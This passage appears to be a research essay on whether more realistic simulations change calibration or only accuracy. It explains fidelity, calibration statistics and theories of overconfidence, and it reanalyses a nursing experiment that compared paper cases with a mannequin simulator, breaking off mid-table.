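# Does a more realistic test change calibration, or only accuracy?

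## What fidelity, accuracy and calibration mean and how they are measured

Calibration is the match between how confident people are in their judgements and how often those judgements are right. A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain on a hundred days is well calibrated if it rains on about seventy of them. Accuracy is the share of judgements that are right, regardless of confidence. Hospitals, airlines and AI companies all measure performance in artificial settings, and they often spend heavily to make those settings more lifelike. The extra realism may change how well people and AI systems perform. Whether it also changes how well their confidence matches their performance is a separate and less familiar question.

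Yang and Thompson (2016), in *Capturing judgement strategies in risk assessments with improved quality of clinical information*, describe 25 cases in which a nurse must judge whether a newly admitted patient is likely to deteriorate. The cases were drawn at random from the records of 673 real patients. Ninety-seven nurses and student nurses first read them in a booklet, which gave five readings for each patient: systolic blood pressure, heart rate, respiratory rate, temperature and level of consciousness. They then judged the same cases presented on a computerised mannequin with a bedside monitor. Each time they answered yes or no to whether the patient was at risk, and rated their confidence in the answer from 0 to 100. The correct answer was "at risk" if the real patient had died, gone into intensive care or needed resuscitation. Yang, Thompson and Bland, in *Effect of improving the realism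 of simulated clinical judgement tasks*, found that the nurses were right less often at the simulated bedside. That result alone doesn't show whether their calibration changed, which also depends on their confidence. If their confidence fell along with their accuracy, a colleague could rely on it as much as before, but if it stayed the same, they had become overconfident.

### Physical and functional fidelity

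Fidelity is how closely a test or training environment resembles the real one. *A Handbook of Flight Simulation Fidelity Requirements for Human Factors Research* (Rehmann, Mitman and Reynolds, 1995), written for the US Federal Aviation Administration, cites a count of at least 22 definitions of the term. In the early 1980s, Hays of the US Army Research Institute settled on a simpler scheme with two dimensions in *ARI's Research Program to Determine Training Simulator Characteristics*. Physical fidelity is how far a simulator looks and feels like the real equipment. Functional fidelity is whether it gives the same information and responds to the user's actions in the same way. A real machine with frozen controls and dead displays has high physical and low functional fidelity, while an interactive line drawing on a screen has low physical and high functional fidelity if it reacts correctly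 to every control.

Physical and functional similarity can have separate effects. Hays reported early results from an experiment in which people learned to true (straighten) a bicycle wheel on training devices that differed in both. Those who practised on the more physically similar devices did better on the actual equipment, while functional similarity made no significant difference. Hays called the findings inconclusive, and because truing a wheel is a manual skill, they may have little relevance to tasks that consist mostly of judgement.

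Moving the nurses from a booklet to a mannequin mainly changed physical fidelity. The same five readings came from a monitor and a body instead of a page. Functional fidelity hardly mattered, because the nurses gave no treatment and so nothing in the room had to react to what they did. This kind of comparison can show what happens when information looks more real, but it is much weaker evidence about settings that change as people act on them.

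An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a file system or a web browser. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) sorts safety tests for agents by how realistic their environments are. The least realistic are recorded logs with no live interaction. Next come environments in which another language model makes up the tools' replies, then working tools isolated from the outside world, and finally live websites and services. *EnvSimBench* (2026) in effect gives an exact criterion for the functional fidelity of simulated environments: each action should produce the right change of state and the right feedback. If an agent deletes a file and the simulated directory still lists it, the simulation has failed on that step, even if the screen looks authentic.

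### Testing and training

A simulator can be used for testing or training, and its fidelity matters for different reasons in each. When it is used as a test, performance in the simulator should match performance in the real task, such as treating patients on a ward or flying an aircraft. Training is mainly meant to improve later performance in the real task, an effect called transfer of training, so how well trainees do during practice matters less.

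For aircraft, Rehmann and colleagues conclude that training and research simulators need different kinds of realism. Training simulators should closely reproduce the layout and feel of the cockpit, so that what pilots learn carries over. Research simulators should put more weight on the surroundings and on motion, so that pilots behave as they would in flight. In medicine, Hamstra, Brydges and colleagues (2014) object in *Reconsidering fidelity in simulation-based training* that fidelity is usually defined by how far a simulator looks, feels and acts like a patient, which puts technology and physical resemblance ahead of educational effectiveness. *Using clinical simulation to study how to improve quality and safety* describes instructors using chicken breasts to teach ultrasound-guided access to blood vessels. Chicken does not look or feel like a human body, but it works well enough for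 learning the technique. A trainee's success rate on chicken would still not be a sound estimate of their success rate with patients.

"High fidelity" therefore means little until someone states the simulation's purpose. *A Framework for the Testing and Validation of Simulated Environments* gives the example of a simulated golf swing, which is useful for training only if the movements are realistic, whereas realistic ergonomics might be irrelevant to training in a purely cognitive task. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, note that AI developers likewise use simulated environments both to evaluate agents and to train them.

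To study how a test's realism affects calibration, researchers can give the same people the same cases in a plain and a realistic version and compare confidence and accuracy across the two. In a training trial, they instead assign people to practice on a realistic or a simple simulator, then give everyone the same test. Any difference in confidence on that test comes from what the trainees learned, or believe they learned, not from the test's realism.

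### The statistics

To measure calibration, a researcher collects many judgements, each with a stated confidence, and groups them into categories such as 50–59% and 60–69%. Yang, Thompson and Bland (2012), in *The effect of clinical experience, judgment task difficulty and time pressure*, set out the usual statistics. Let n be the number of judgements and nⱼ the number in category j. Let cⱼ be the mean confidence in that category and aⱼ the share of its judgements that were correct, and let c and a be the same two quantities for all judgements together. With everything on a scale from 0 to 1:

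- Calibration score = (1/n) Σ nⱼ (cⱼ − aⱼ)²
- Overconfidence score = c − a
- Resolution = (1/n) Σ nⱼ (aⱼ − a)²
- Normalised resolution = resolution / [a(1 − a)]

The calibration score is 0 when the share correct equals the stated confidence in every category, so lower is better. Because the gaps are squared, the score doesn't show whether confidence was too high or too low. A positive overconfidence score means that confidence exceeds accuracy on average, and a negative one means underconfidence. A calibration curve shows both the size and the direction of the gaps, with confidence on the horizontal axis and the share correct on the vertical. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence. On a yes-or-no question, ratings under 50% are hard to interpret, since a nurse who thinks an answer is probably wrong ought to switch to the other one. Yang and colleagues left such ratings, 7.5% of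 the total, out of their curves.

Resolution measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Someone who states 80% for every judgement and is right 80% of the time has a perfect calibration score of 0, but their resolution is also 0, and their ratings are useless for deciding which answers to check. The maximum resolution is a(1 − a), where a is accuracy. Dividing resolution by this maximum gives the normalised version, which runs from 0 to 1. *Measures of discrimination skill in probabilistic judgment* (Yaniv, Yates and Smith, 1991) proposed a related measure, which can be read as the percentage of variance in outcomes that the judge accounts for.

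AI researchers mostly report three other measures. The Brier score is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It combines the quantities above. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives a short derivation of a result from 1973:

Brier score = calibration score − resolution + a(1 − a)

Meteorologists call the calibration score "reliability". Siegert shows that it equals how much the Brier score would improve if each stated confidence were replaced by the share of correct judgements in its category. The sum of the Brier score's components is exact when all the judgements in a category have the same stated confidence. If a researcher puts ratings of 83% and 87% into one category, a remainder can appear.

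Expected calibration error averages the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy in each category, while the calibration score averages the squared gap. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is closer to resolution. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as how often a randomly drawn correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly drawn incorrect one. A value of 0.5 means that confidence distinguishes correct from incorrect predictions no better than chance.

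These numbers are easy to misread when comparing papers. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) subtracts both the Brier score and the expected calibration error from 1, so that higher is better. Its printed formula for AUROC counts only pairs in which the success has strictly higher confidence, while *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) gives half credit for ties. The difference matters when people or models use only a few round numbers, because ties are then common. AUROC and resolution can also disagree completely. Someone who is fully confident in every wrong answer and has no confidence in any right one gets a normalised resolution of 1, because the ratings perfectly separate right answers from wrong ones, but an AUROC of 0, because they rank every wrong answer above every right one.

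A statistical correction can in principle fix poor calibration, but it cannot improve resolution, as Zhu and Ebert point out for weather forecasts. If a more realistic test only shifted everyone's confidence relative to their accuracy, an analyst with enough data from the realistic setting could correct the shift.

### An invented example

Suppose a group of nurses makes 100 judgements on paper. They state 90% confidence in 50 of them and get 45 right, and 70% confidence in the other 50 and get 35 right. Their accuracy is 0.80 and their calibration is perfect. In a realistic version of the same cases, they get 40 of the first 50 right and 30 of the other 50. The table gives the statistics for the paper version and for three ways their confidence might respond to the realistic one. AUROC gives half credit for ties.

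| | Paper | Realistic: confidence unchanged | Realistic: confidence falls by 10 points | Realistic: confidence spreads out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 90% and 70% | 90% and 70% | 80% and 60% | 90% and 50% |
| Correct, out of 50 each | 45 and 35 | 40 and 30 | 40 and 30 | 40 and 30 |
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Overconfidence score | 0 | +0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Calibration score | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |
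| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Resolution | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Normalised resolution | 0.063 | 0.048 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| AUROC | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Brier score | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.21 |

Accuracy drops by the same ten points in all three realistic versions, yet the nurses may end up overconfident or perfectly calibrated. We therefore can't infer a change in calibration from a fall in accuracy alone. People tend to be overconfident on hard items and underconfident on easy ones (the hard-easy effect), so their confidence may fall less than their accuracy when a task gets harder, but this has to be measured.

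In the last column the overconfidence score is 0 although the nurses are miscalibrated, because too much confidence in one half of the cases cancels too little in the other. A study that reports only the average gap would miss the miscalibration. The Brier score worsens from 0.15 to 0.20 even when calibration stays perfect, because a(1 − a) rises from 0.16 to 0.21 as accuracy falls. Resolution stays at 0.01 throughout, since the two groups of judgements remain 20 points apart in accuracy, but normalised resolution and AUROC fall slightly. So the choice of statistic can determine whether realism appears to have made confidence less informative.

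Small samples also inflate the calibration score. If a perfectly calibrated nurse makes 25 judgements, spread over five levels of confidence from 50% to 90%, the share correct at each level will differ from the stated confidence by chance. The score squares these differences, so its expected value is about 0.04, four times the miscalibration in the table. The overconfidence score has no such bias, because chance errors in either direction cancel on average. With 25 cases per person, therefore, a calibration score somewhat above zero is weak evidence of miscalibration.

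### Three things called confidence

All of these statistics require item-level confidence, a stated probability that a particular judgement or task is right. *The Effects of Gender and Instructions* opens with a typical example: which is longer, the Suez Canal or the Panama Canal, and how probable is it that your answer is correct? For an AI agent, the equivalent is the probability that it will complete a task. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, ask for that probability before, during and after a coding task. They compute overconfidence as the mean estimate minus the actual success rate, the same subtraction as for the nurses. The estimate comes from a separate agent that runs on the same underlying model, so it is self-knowledge only in a loose sense. The item can also be a single step of the agent's work instead of the whole task.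 Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, show by a counterexample that good calibration on the steps does not guarantee good calibration on the whole task.

Self-assessment is a person's general rating of their own skill, or of what they gained from a course. For example, an instructor might ask trainees at the end of a training day to rate their confidence in managing a cardiac arrest from one to five. A four on that scale does not mean an 80% chance of a specific outcome, so researchers cannot compute a calibration score from it. They can still check whether trainees who rate themselves higher perform better, or whether ratings rise after a course while skill does not. These comparisons do not show whether trainees would know when to doubt their own answer about a particular patient.

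Evaluator's confidence is how sure the people running a test are that its result will hold in the real setting. Researchers often doubt that it will. Yang, Thompson and colleagues, in *The effect of improving task representativeness on capturing nurses' risk assessment judgements*, call the validity of studies based on paper cases questionable, because such cases only partly reflect real clinical environments. Rehmann and colleagues advise researchers to verify any simulator result in operation before drawing definite conclusions, however good the simulator. Evaluators can also be well or badly calibrated, but measuring this requires a series of explicit forecasts and a record of the outcomes. One test result that fails to hold in the real setting is no more proof of overconfidence than one wrong answer given with 90% confidence.

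Realism can change an evaluator's confidence without changing item-level calibration. In the invented example, suppose the nurses lower their confidence by ten points at the simulated bedside and stay perfectly calibrated. A hospital that wants to know how often they will be right on the ward then has two estimates, 0.80 from the booklet and 0.70 from the simulated bedside, and it may have good reason to trust the lower one.

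## Theories of why realism might change confidence and accuracy by different amounts

Psychologists have proposed several reasons why a more realistic test might change people's accuracy and confidence by different amounts. Most come from a long dispute over why people are overconfident when answering quiz questions, so applying them to simulators involves some extrapolation.

### Representative design and the ecological account

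In the 1940s the psychologist Egon Brunswik argued that experimenters should sample situations as carefully as they sample people. This approach, called representative design, means drawing test cases at random from the setting the researcher wants to learn about. In a study that Hoffrage and Hertwig describe, an experimenter interrupted a woman at various moments and asked what was most conspicuous to her just then. Brunswik conceded that the resulting situations might "not be perfectly representative of 'life'", but thought they were far more representative than anything designed in a laboratory.

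Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991) built a theory of confidence on this idea in *Probabilistic Mental Models*. Suppose a student has to say which of two German cities has more inhabitants. If she remembers both populations, she can answer with certainty. Otherwise she looks for a cue that separates them, such as whether only one has a team in the Bundesliga, the top German football league. Among West German cities with more than 100,000 people, the city with the team was larger in 91% of such pairs. According to the theory, she chooses that city, and her confidence is the success rate she has learned for that cue from experience. If the cue doesn't separate the cities, she tries another, and if no cue does, she guesses and states 50% confidence.

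Her calibration then depends on how the questions were chosen. If the pairs are a random sample, the football cue will be right about as often as she expects. But quiz writers like surprising questions. Gigerenzer and colleagues give the example of whether New York or Rome is farther north, which almost everyone gets wrong (it is Rome). A quiz full of such questions lowers her accuracy but not her confidence. This ecological account of overconfidence implies that randomly sampling questions from a familiar setting should remove most of it.

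To test it, they drew 25 of the 65 West German cities of that size at random and asked 80 students at the University of Konstanz about all 300 possible pairs. The same students answered 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study. They were 13.8 percentage points overconfident on the general-knowledge questions and 0.9 points underconfident on the cities. Warning half of these students about overconfidence made no difference. In a second experiment, with 97 new students and a fresh sample of cities, overconfidence was between 14 and 17 points on the general-knowledge questions and between 1 and 4 on the cities.

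The students were still imperfectly calibrated on the random city pairs. When they said they were 100% sure, they were right 90.8% of the time, and they were underconfident at the lower end of the scale. These errors cancelled out in the average.

After every 50 questions, the students also estimated how many they had got right. On the general-knowledge questions they were off by about one on average, despite their overconfidence in single answers. On the city questions their estimates were about nine too low. Gigerenzer and colleagues suggest that people base these estimates on their experience of earlier tests, which tend to be tricky. A more representative test could therefore make people's confidence in single answers better calibrated while making their estimates of their overall score worse.

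Griffin and Tversky objected in *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence* (1992) that the city questions were easier. Students got 72% of them right, compared with 53% of the general-knowledge questions, and people are generally less overconfident on easy questions. Gigerenzer and colleagues had picked out 50 city questions as hard as the general-knowledge ones and found that overconfidence returned. They took this as evidence that how the questions were selected, rather than their topic, caused the overconfidence. But the result would be the same if difficulty alone drove overconfidence.

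Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, later collected 95 results from hand-picked sets of two-choice questions and 35 from randomly sampled sets. They then compared only the harder sets, matching hand-picked and random sets with the same accuracy. The table shows their averages beside the results from the first Konstanz experiment.

| Questions | Correct | Mean confidence | Overconfidence score |
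|---|---|---|---|
| Konstanz, hand-picked | 52.9% | 66.7% | +13.8 points |
| Konstanz, random | 71.7% | 70.8% | −0.9 points |
| Review, hand-picked | 64% | 73% | +9 points |
| Review, random | 72% | 73% | +1 point |
| Review, hard and hand-picked | 65% | 75% | +10 points |
| Review, hard and random | 65% | 70% | +5 points |

In the review, average confidence was identical for hand-picked and random sets, as the ecological account predicts, and only accuracy differed. Among equally hard sets, random sampling halved overconfidence. The comparison rests on only 12 random sets and on studies that differed in many other ways, so the exact size of the reduction is uncertain. It is still fairly good evidence that selection affects overconfidence apart from its effect on difficulty.

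There is less evidence from professional work. Lakhlifi, Kouzy and colleagues (2025), in *Physicians' metacognition in medical decision-making*, suspected that unrepresentative cases had exaggerated doctors' overconfidence. They wrote 60 short descriptions of patients with acute headaches, based on clinical guidelines and checked by headache specialists. Fifty-two French doctors decided whether each patient needed urgent investigation and rated their confidence. The doctors were overconfident, though less so than earlier research had suggested, and their confidence ratings distinguished right answers from wrong ones reasonably well. This is only a partial test of Brunswik's idea, because the researchers wrote the cases and made half of them urgent, while a random sample of headache patients could have a very different mix.

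### The hard-easy effect

Griffin and Tversky's objection relied on the hard-easy effect. In 1977 Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff reported that people were overconfident on question sets where they got fewer than about 75% right, and underconfident on easier sets. If this holds generally, any change that makes a test harder, including added realism, will also make people look more overconfident.

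Part of the effect is a statistical artefact. Juslin and colleagues describe three ways it can arise even if people have no psychological bias.

One theory is that the limits of the confidence scale distort people's ratings. On a two-choice question, ratings run from 50% (guessing) to 100% (certain). Suppose people have an accurate sense of their chances but make small, careless errors when they turn it into a number. Errors at 100% can only lower the rating, and errors at 50% can only raise it. Ratings will therefore be too low on average on a very easy test and too high on a very hard one.

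Another theory comes from how the overconfidence score is calculated. The score is confidence minus accuracy, so any chance error in measured accuracy enters it with the opposite sign. For example, if a nurse's confidence and true accuracy are both 75% and she judges 25 cases, her measured accuracy will vary by chance with a standard deviation of about nine points. If she gets 17 right (68%), the cases look hard and she looks seven points overconfident. If she gets 21 right (84%), the cases look easy and she looks nine points underconfident.

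The third theory is regression to the mean, which Ido Erev, Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu made central to the debate in 1994. When researchers group judgements by stated confidence, the group with the highest ratings includes many judgements whose ratings were raised by random error, so the share correct in that group will be lower than the ratings. If researchers could instead group the same judgements by their real chance of being correct, they would find that the ratings were too low for the judgements most likely to be correct.

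Juslin and colleagues reanalysed 17 randomly sampled question sets from their own laboratory to estimate how much of the effect remains without such distortions. They modelled the errors at the ends of the scale and subtracted their influence. They also measured difficulty on one part of each set and overconfidence on another, so that the same chance variation couldn't affect both. Before these corrections, overconfidence was about six points higher on a set where people scored ten points lower. After the corrections, it was two points higher, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. They advise caution about this estimate because each correction depends on assumptions, and errors in them can add up.

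The hard-easy effect makes comparisons between plain and realistic tests difficult to interpret. In the invented nurse example, accuracy was ten points lower in the simulator. Across all 35 randomly sampled sets in the review, a drop that large went with about five points more overconfidence. An increase of that size in the simulator would not be evidence that realism itself affects how people judge their own knowledge. Small print or a noisy room might have had the same effect. To isolate the effect of realism, a researcher would need a plain test that was just as hard.

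An artefact can still matter in practice. If a doctor's 90% ratings turn out right only 80% of the time, a colleague who relies on them will make mistakes whether the cause is a bias or random error. Juslin and colleagues accept that some of the regression is a stable feature of people and tasks, which would reappear if someone repeated the study. Harvey (1997), in *Confidence in judgment*, objects that those who call overconfidence an artefact seem to mean something different by "overconfidence" than the psychologists who first tried to explain it. The dispute is mainly about causes, which affect what remedy a hospital needs. Getting staff to give steadier ratings might reduce random error but wouldn't correct a real bias.

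Harder tests can change resolution, which is how well confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, as well as average confidence. Baranski and Petrusic (1994), in *The calibration and resolution of confidence in perceptual judgments*, found the hard-easy effect in visual comparisons, and resolution also fell as the comparisons became harder. If a realistic test is harder in the same way, people's confidence will be a poorer guide to which of their answers need checking. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* reports a 2007 finding by Don Moore and Deborah Small that people overestimate their own performance on hard tasks but rank themselves too low relative to others. After a demanding simulation, trainees might therefore overestimate their score and still think their colleagues did better.

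### Extra detail and the strength of evidence

Realistic tests usually contain more detail than plain ones. In Stuart Oskamp's *Overconfidence in Case-Study Judgments* (1965), eight clinical psychologists and 24 psychology students read about a real man's life in four stages. The first stage gave a few basic facts, and the later ones added his childhood, then his school and college years, then his army service and life afterwards. After each stage, the readers answered the same 25 five-choice questions about his behaviour and attitudes and stated how confident they were.

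| Information so far | Correct | Mean confidence | Overconfidence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic facts | 26.0% | 33.2% | +7.2 points |
| Plus childhood | 23.0% | 39.2% | +16.2 points |
| Plus school and college | 28.4% | 46.0% | +17.6 points |
| Plus army and later life | 27.8% | 52.8% | +25.0 points |

In Oskamp's study, reading extra pages raised people's confidence by almost 20 points but hardly changed their accuracy on questions where guessing would have produced 20% correct answers. If realism has the same effect, people will become more overconfident even though the test is no harder.

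But the study used only one case, and its readers never did much better than chance. The biography may have contained little that helped with those questions. Answering the same questions four times could also have made people more attached to their earlier answers.

Later experiments used tasks in which people had some skill. *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence* (Tsai, Klayman and Hastie, 2008) reports three studies in which confidence rose more than accuracy as people received more information. In one, experts on American college football predicted the results of games without knowing which teams were playing (The Health Care Blog, *More information makes you more confident if not more accurate*, 2011). Tsai and colleagues suggest that people don't allow for the limits on how much information they can use. Someone who can effectively combine only a few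 facts may still feel better informed after reading thirty.

Realistic detail can also make predictions worse. In a betting experiment in *The illusion of knowledge* (2007), sports fans who knew the team names earned less than fans who did not, yet they believed the names helped them. Team names are the kind of detail someone would add to make an abstract prediction task more realistic.

More information can reduce overconfidence as well as increase it. When people estimate a quantity by giving a range that should contain the true value, extra information can improve their estimates and also lead them to widen their ranges, making them less overconfident. The content of the information and the way people express their uncertainty seem to matter as much as the amount of information.

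Griffin and Tversky offered a way to predict which details will do harm by distinguishing the strength of evidence (how extreme it is) from its weight (how reliable it is). *Decision Under Conflict* (Tversky, 1990) gives the example of a letter of recommendation, where strength is the warmth of the praise and weight is the credibility of the writer. People pay too much attention to strength and too little to weight, so they are overconfident when evidence is striking but unreliable and underconfident when it is reliable but unremarkable.

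A coin example illustrates the difference. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be one that lands heads 60% of the time or one that lands heads 40% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds that it is the 60% coin by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5, so only the number of heads minus the number of tails matters. Four heads in five tosses is three more heads than tails, which gives a probability of 0.77 that it is the 60% coin. Nineteen heads in 33 tosses is five more heads than tails, which gives a probability of 0.88. Someone who judged by the proportion of heads would be more confident after the five tosses (80% heads) than after the 33 (58%), even though the 33 tosses are stronger evidence.

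Tversky also describes a study in which people played a series of games, choosing in each whether to cooperate with a partner or act selfishly. They were significantly overconfident in predicting the choices of someone they had met only briefly, and slightly underconfident in predicting their own. A brief meeting can leave a strong impression based on little evidence, whereas people know a great deal about themselves.

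By the same reasoning, a simulated patient who groans and sweats should make people overconfident if the groaning is poor evidence for the diagnosis. But if a more realistic test lets a nurse watch a patient for an hour and see small, consistent changes, it adds more to the weight of the evidence than to its strength. She might then be less confident than the evidence justifies.

### Regular cues and feedback

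The ecological account assumes that people have learned how reliable their cues are, which Gigerenzer and colleagues call a bold assumption. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) agree on two conditions for trusting people's intuitions, though Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of judgement and Klein had studied how fire commanders and other experts make good decisions under pressure. The environment must contain valid cues to what is happening, and people must have had enough practice, with good feedback, to learn them.

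Their examples show why a realistic appearance is not enough. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could detect dangerous infections in babies before blood tests came back positive. At first they couldn't explain how, but interviews revealed the cues they used, some of which were missing from the medical and nursing literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A test based on textbook signs would leave out many of these cues, even if the mannequin were lifelike. An experienced nurse might then do worse than she does at work, and if the scene felt familiar, she might not realise why.

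Kahneman had met the opposite problem as a young psychologist in the Israeli army, where he assessed candidates for officer training. After watching them in field tests and interviewing them, he was convinced that he could tell who would do well, but statistics from the training school showed that these assessments had almost no predictive value. Even after repeated feedback about the overall results, he still felt that he understood each candidate, and he later called this feeling the illusion of validity. Observing people in action had made him confident without giving him valid cues.

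Kahneman and Klein argue that confidence often depends more on how well the available information fits together than on its quality. Flimsy, repetitive evidence can therefore produce too much confidence. This may be a particular risk in simulations. Real patients often present conflicting signs, but if a designer makes a simulated patient's story, appearance and monitor readings all suggest the same diagnosis, each extra detail makes the picture more coherent without adding much independent evidence.

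People can also learn the wrong lesson from real experience. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who had frequent intuitions about which patients would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, but he didn't wash his hands between patients and infected them himself, so his predictions came true and his confidence seemed justified. Cases drawn at random from his ward would have been representative, but they would only have confirmed his mistaken belief in his intuitions. Random sampling should produce good calibration only where people have had a fair chance to learn from their setting.

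### Sampling cases and presenting them

A test can be realistic in the cases it contains or in the way it presents them. Realistic sampling means that the cases, including their difficulty and the proportion that turn out badly, match those in the real setting. Realistic presentation means that each case looks and behaves as it would there. A booklet describing a random sample of ward patients has realistic sampling but not realistic presentation. A sophisticated simulator can present cases realistically, but its sampling is unrealistic if it stages a rare emergency every afternoon, and trainees who judged real patients by it would expect far too many emergencies.

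The theories differ mainly on which kind of realism matters. On the ecological account, replacing hand-picked cases with a random sample should reduce overconfidence, even if the cases remain on paper. More realistic presentation should make little difference unless it adds or removes cues that people have learned to use. Research on extra information implies that presentation can change calibration even when the cases stay the same, usually by raising confidence more than accuracy. On the statistical explanation of the hard-easy effect, either case selection or presentation can affect calibration by changing the test's difficulty. Kahneman and Klein's conditions instead concern whether the cues in the test are valid and whether the people taking it have had the chance to learn them.

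An experiment could separate these effects by giving people both hand-picked and randomly sampled cases, each in a plain and a realistic form. If it changed both kinds of realism at once, a random sample might reduce overconfidence while vivid presentation increased it, leaving average overconfidence unchanged. The nursing experiments partly avoid this problem because they used the same cases in both versions, so the choice of cases cannot explain any change in calibration.

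## Experiments in which the same nurses judged cases on paper and in a simulator

Yang and colleagues' nursing experiment at the University of York is the most direct test of whether realistic presentation changes calibration. The 97 nurses and students were less accurate in the simulator than with the booklet (P = 0.0002), and also less confident (P = 0.03). A P value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the format had no effect, so chance is an unlikely explanation for either result. Overconfidence (P = 0.06), calibration (P = 0.85) and resolution (P = 0.76) scores did not differ significantly between the formats.

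Yang and colleagues suspected that clinicians might look miscalibrated only because paper cases represent the ward poorly. Calibration was no better in the simulator, so they concluded that realism had lowered accuracy and confidence without changing calibration, and that miscalibration may be a systematic cognitive bias in nurses. Both conclusions have problems. A non-significant difference doesn't show that two conditions are the same, and the simulator was more realistic than the booklet in only some respects.

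### How large a change the experiment could have missed

With a P value of 0.06, the 95% confidence interval for the change in overconfidence just includes zero and extends to about twice the observed change. The result is therefore equally compatible with no change and with a change twice as large.

The nurses very probably became slightly more overconfident in the simulator. If the P values come from ordinary paired t-tests, accuracy fell on average by about 3.9 times the standard error of the change (the uncertainty in the average), and confidence fell by about 2.2 times its standard error. Overconfidence could have fallen with a P value of 0.06 only if the changes in confidence varied nearly five times as much from nurse to nurse as the changes in accuracy. That is implausible, because the nurses' average confidence in the simulator had a standard deviation of only about 11 points.

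Yang and colleagues' second analysis of the same judgements gives a rough idea of the size of the change. They measured accuracy as the correlation between a nurse's answers and what happened to the patients, which averaged 0.55 on paper and 0.50 in the simulator. If half the patients are at risk and a nurse says "at risk" about half the time, this correlation equals twice the share correct minus one, so a fall of 0.05 is about 2.5 percentage points of accuracy. The nurses got about 74% right in the simulator, so probably about 76% on paper. Since their confidence fell too, overconfidence must have risen by less than accuracy fell, perhaps by one or two points. Doubling that gives an upper limit of about four points.

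The hard-easy effect alone would also produce a rise in overconfidence of roughly one or two points. At the rate in Juslin and colleagues' randomly sampled quiz sets, a 2.5-point drop in accuracy would come with a little over one point more overconfidence. The York experiment had no paper test as hard as the simulator, so it can't show whether realism or difficulty caused the rise.

The calibration score is even less sensitive to small changes, because it squares them. If a perfectly calibrated group became two percentage points overconfident at every level of confidence, its score would rise by only 0.0004. In the simulator the median score was 0.048, not far above the roughly 0.04 that chance alone would give a perfectly calibrated nurse. Chance also inflates resolution. If a nurse's ratings carried no information, her normalised resolution over 25 judgements at five levels of confidence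 would still average about 0.17. The medians in the simulator were just under 0.20. High P values on these two measures are therefore weak evidence that nothing changed.

To show that calibration is the same in two formats, researchers would have to decide in advance how large a difference matters and then show that the whole confidence interval falls within that limit. On the rough figures above, the York experiment might meet a limit of five points, but not one or two. This makes it fairly good evidence against a large effect. But the simulator made the task only slightly harder, so overconfidence would have risen by only about 2.5 points even if confidence hadn't changed.

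### What differed between the booklet and the simulator

Both formats used the same 25 cases, which came from 20 patients because Yang and colleagues repeated five to check whether nurses answered consistently. In the simulator, the bedside monitor displayed four of the five readings, and the mannequin made breathing sounds in time with the monitor.

The fifth reading, level of consciousness, differed most between the booklet and the simulator. The booklet gave it as "alert", "reacting to voice" or "reacting to pain". In the simulator, an alert patient complained of feeling really ill, a patient reacting to voice shouted for his wife, and a patient reacting to pain moaned. On a ward, a nurse would judge this by talking to the patient and watching the response, but the mannequin couldn't interact, so the researchers told the nurses beforehand what each sound meant. Having to remember this,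 which neither the booklet nor a real patient would have required, may explain some of the drop in accuracy.

All 25 cases also shared one background story, which *Do nurses reason 'adaptively' in time limited situations* (Yang, Thompson and Bland, 2014) reproduces. The patient was a 63-year-old engineer with a tender abdomen who had been vomiting for two days. The readings came from 20 different people, but the nurses saw them all presented as this man's. The experienced nurses nevertheless confirmed that the simulated room resembled their workplaces.

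The sample of patients was only partly realistic. The researchers drew ten patients at random from those who later deteriorated and ten from the rest. An even split makes the statistics more efficient, but most emergency patients admitted to hospital don't deteriorate so badly. A nurse whose confidence reflected how often these signs lead to a crisis on her own ward could have been miscalibrated in the experiment for that reason alone, and equally so on paper and in the simulator.

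This undermines the inference to a cognitive bias. If an unrepresentative selection of cases had caused the nurses' miscalibration, as the ecological account of overconfidence would suggest, the miscalibration would have persisted in the simulator. The results count against unrealistic presentation as the main cause, but they don't test whether unrealistic sampling was responsible.

Every nurse also did the booklet first and the simulator five to seven days later. Yang and colleagues argue that this order is unlikely to explain the lower accuracy in the simulator, since the nurses received no feedback and familiarity should have helped them the second time. That is reasonable, although boredom could have lowered their accuracy. The argument is weaker for confidence, because people may feel surer when they meet a case again, even if nobody has told them whether they were right. If so, the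 simulator lowered confidence by more than the experiment shows. Giving half the nurses the simulator first would have separated the effect of order from the effect of format.

The two formats may also have differed in their time limits. In the simulator, the nurses had 20 seconds to judge each of the first 12 cases and record an answer, and no limit on the other 13. Yang and colleagues state that both formats allowed the same amount of time, which leaves open whether the first 12 booklet cases also had individual limits. If they didn't, the comparison mixes the effect of realism with the effect of time pressure.

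Finally, the P values account for variation among nurses but not among patients. With 97 nurses, the experiment estimates fairly precisely how format affected judgements about these 20 patients. A different 20 might have included more or fewer whose condition was easier to recognise on a monitor than in a table of figures, so the effect might have been different.

### Students and experienced nurses

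Yang and colleagues reported the simulator results separately for the 63 students and the 34 experienced nurses, who had worked for 12 years on average.

| In the simulator | Students | Experienced nurses |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 73.7% | 73.5% |
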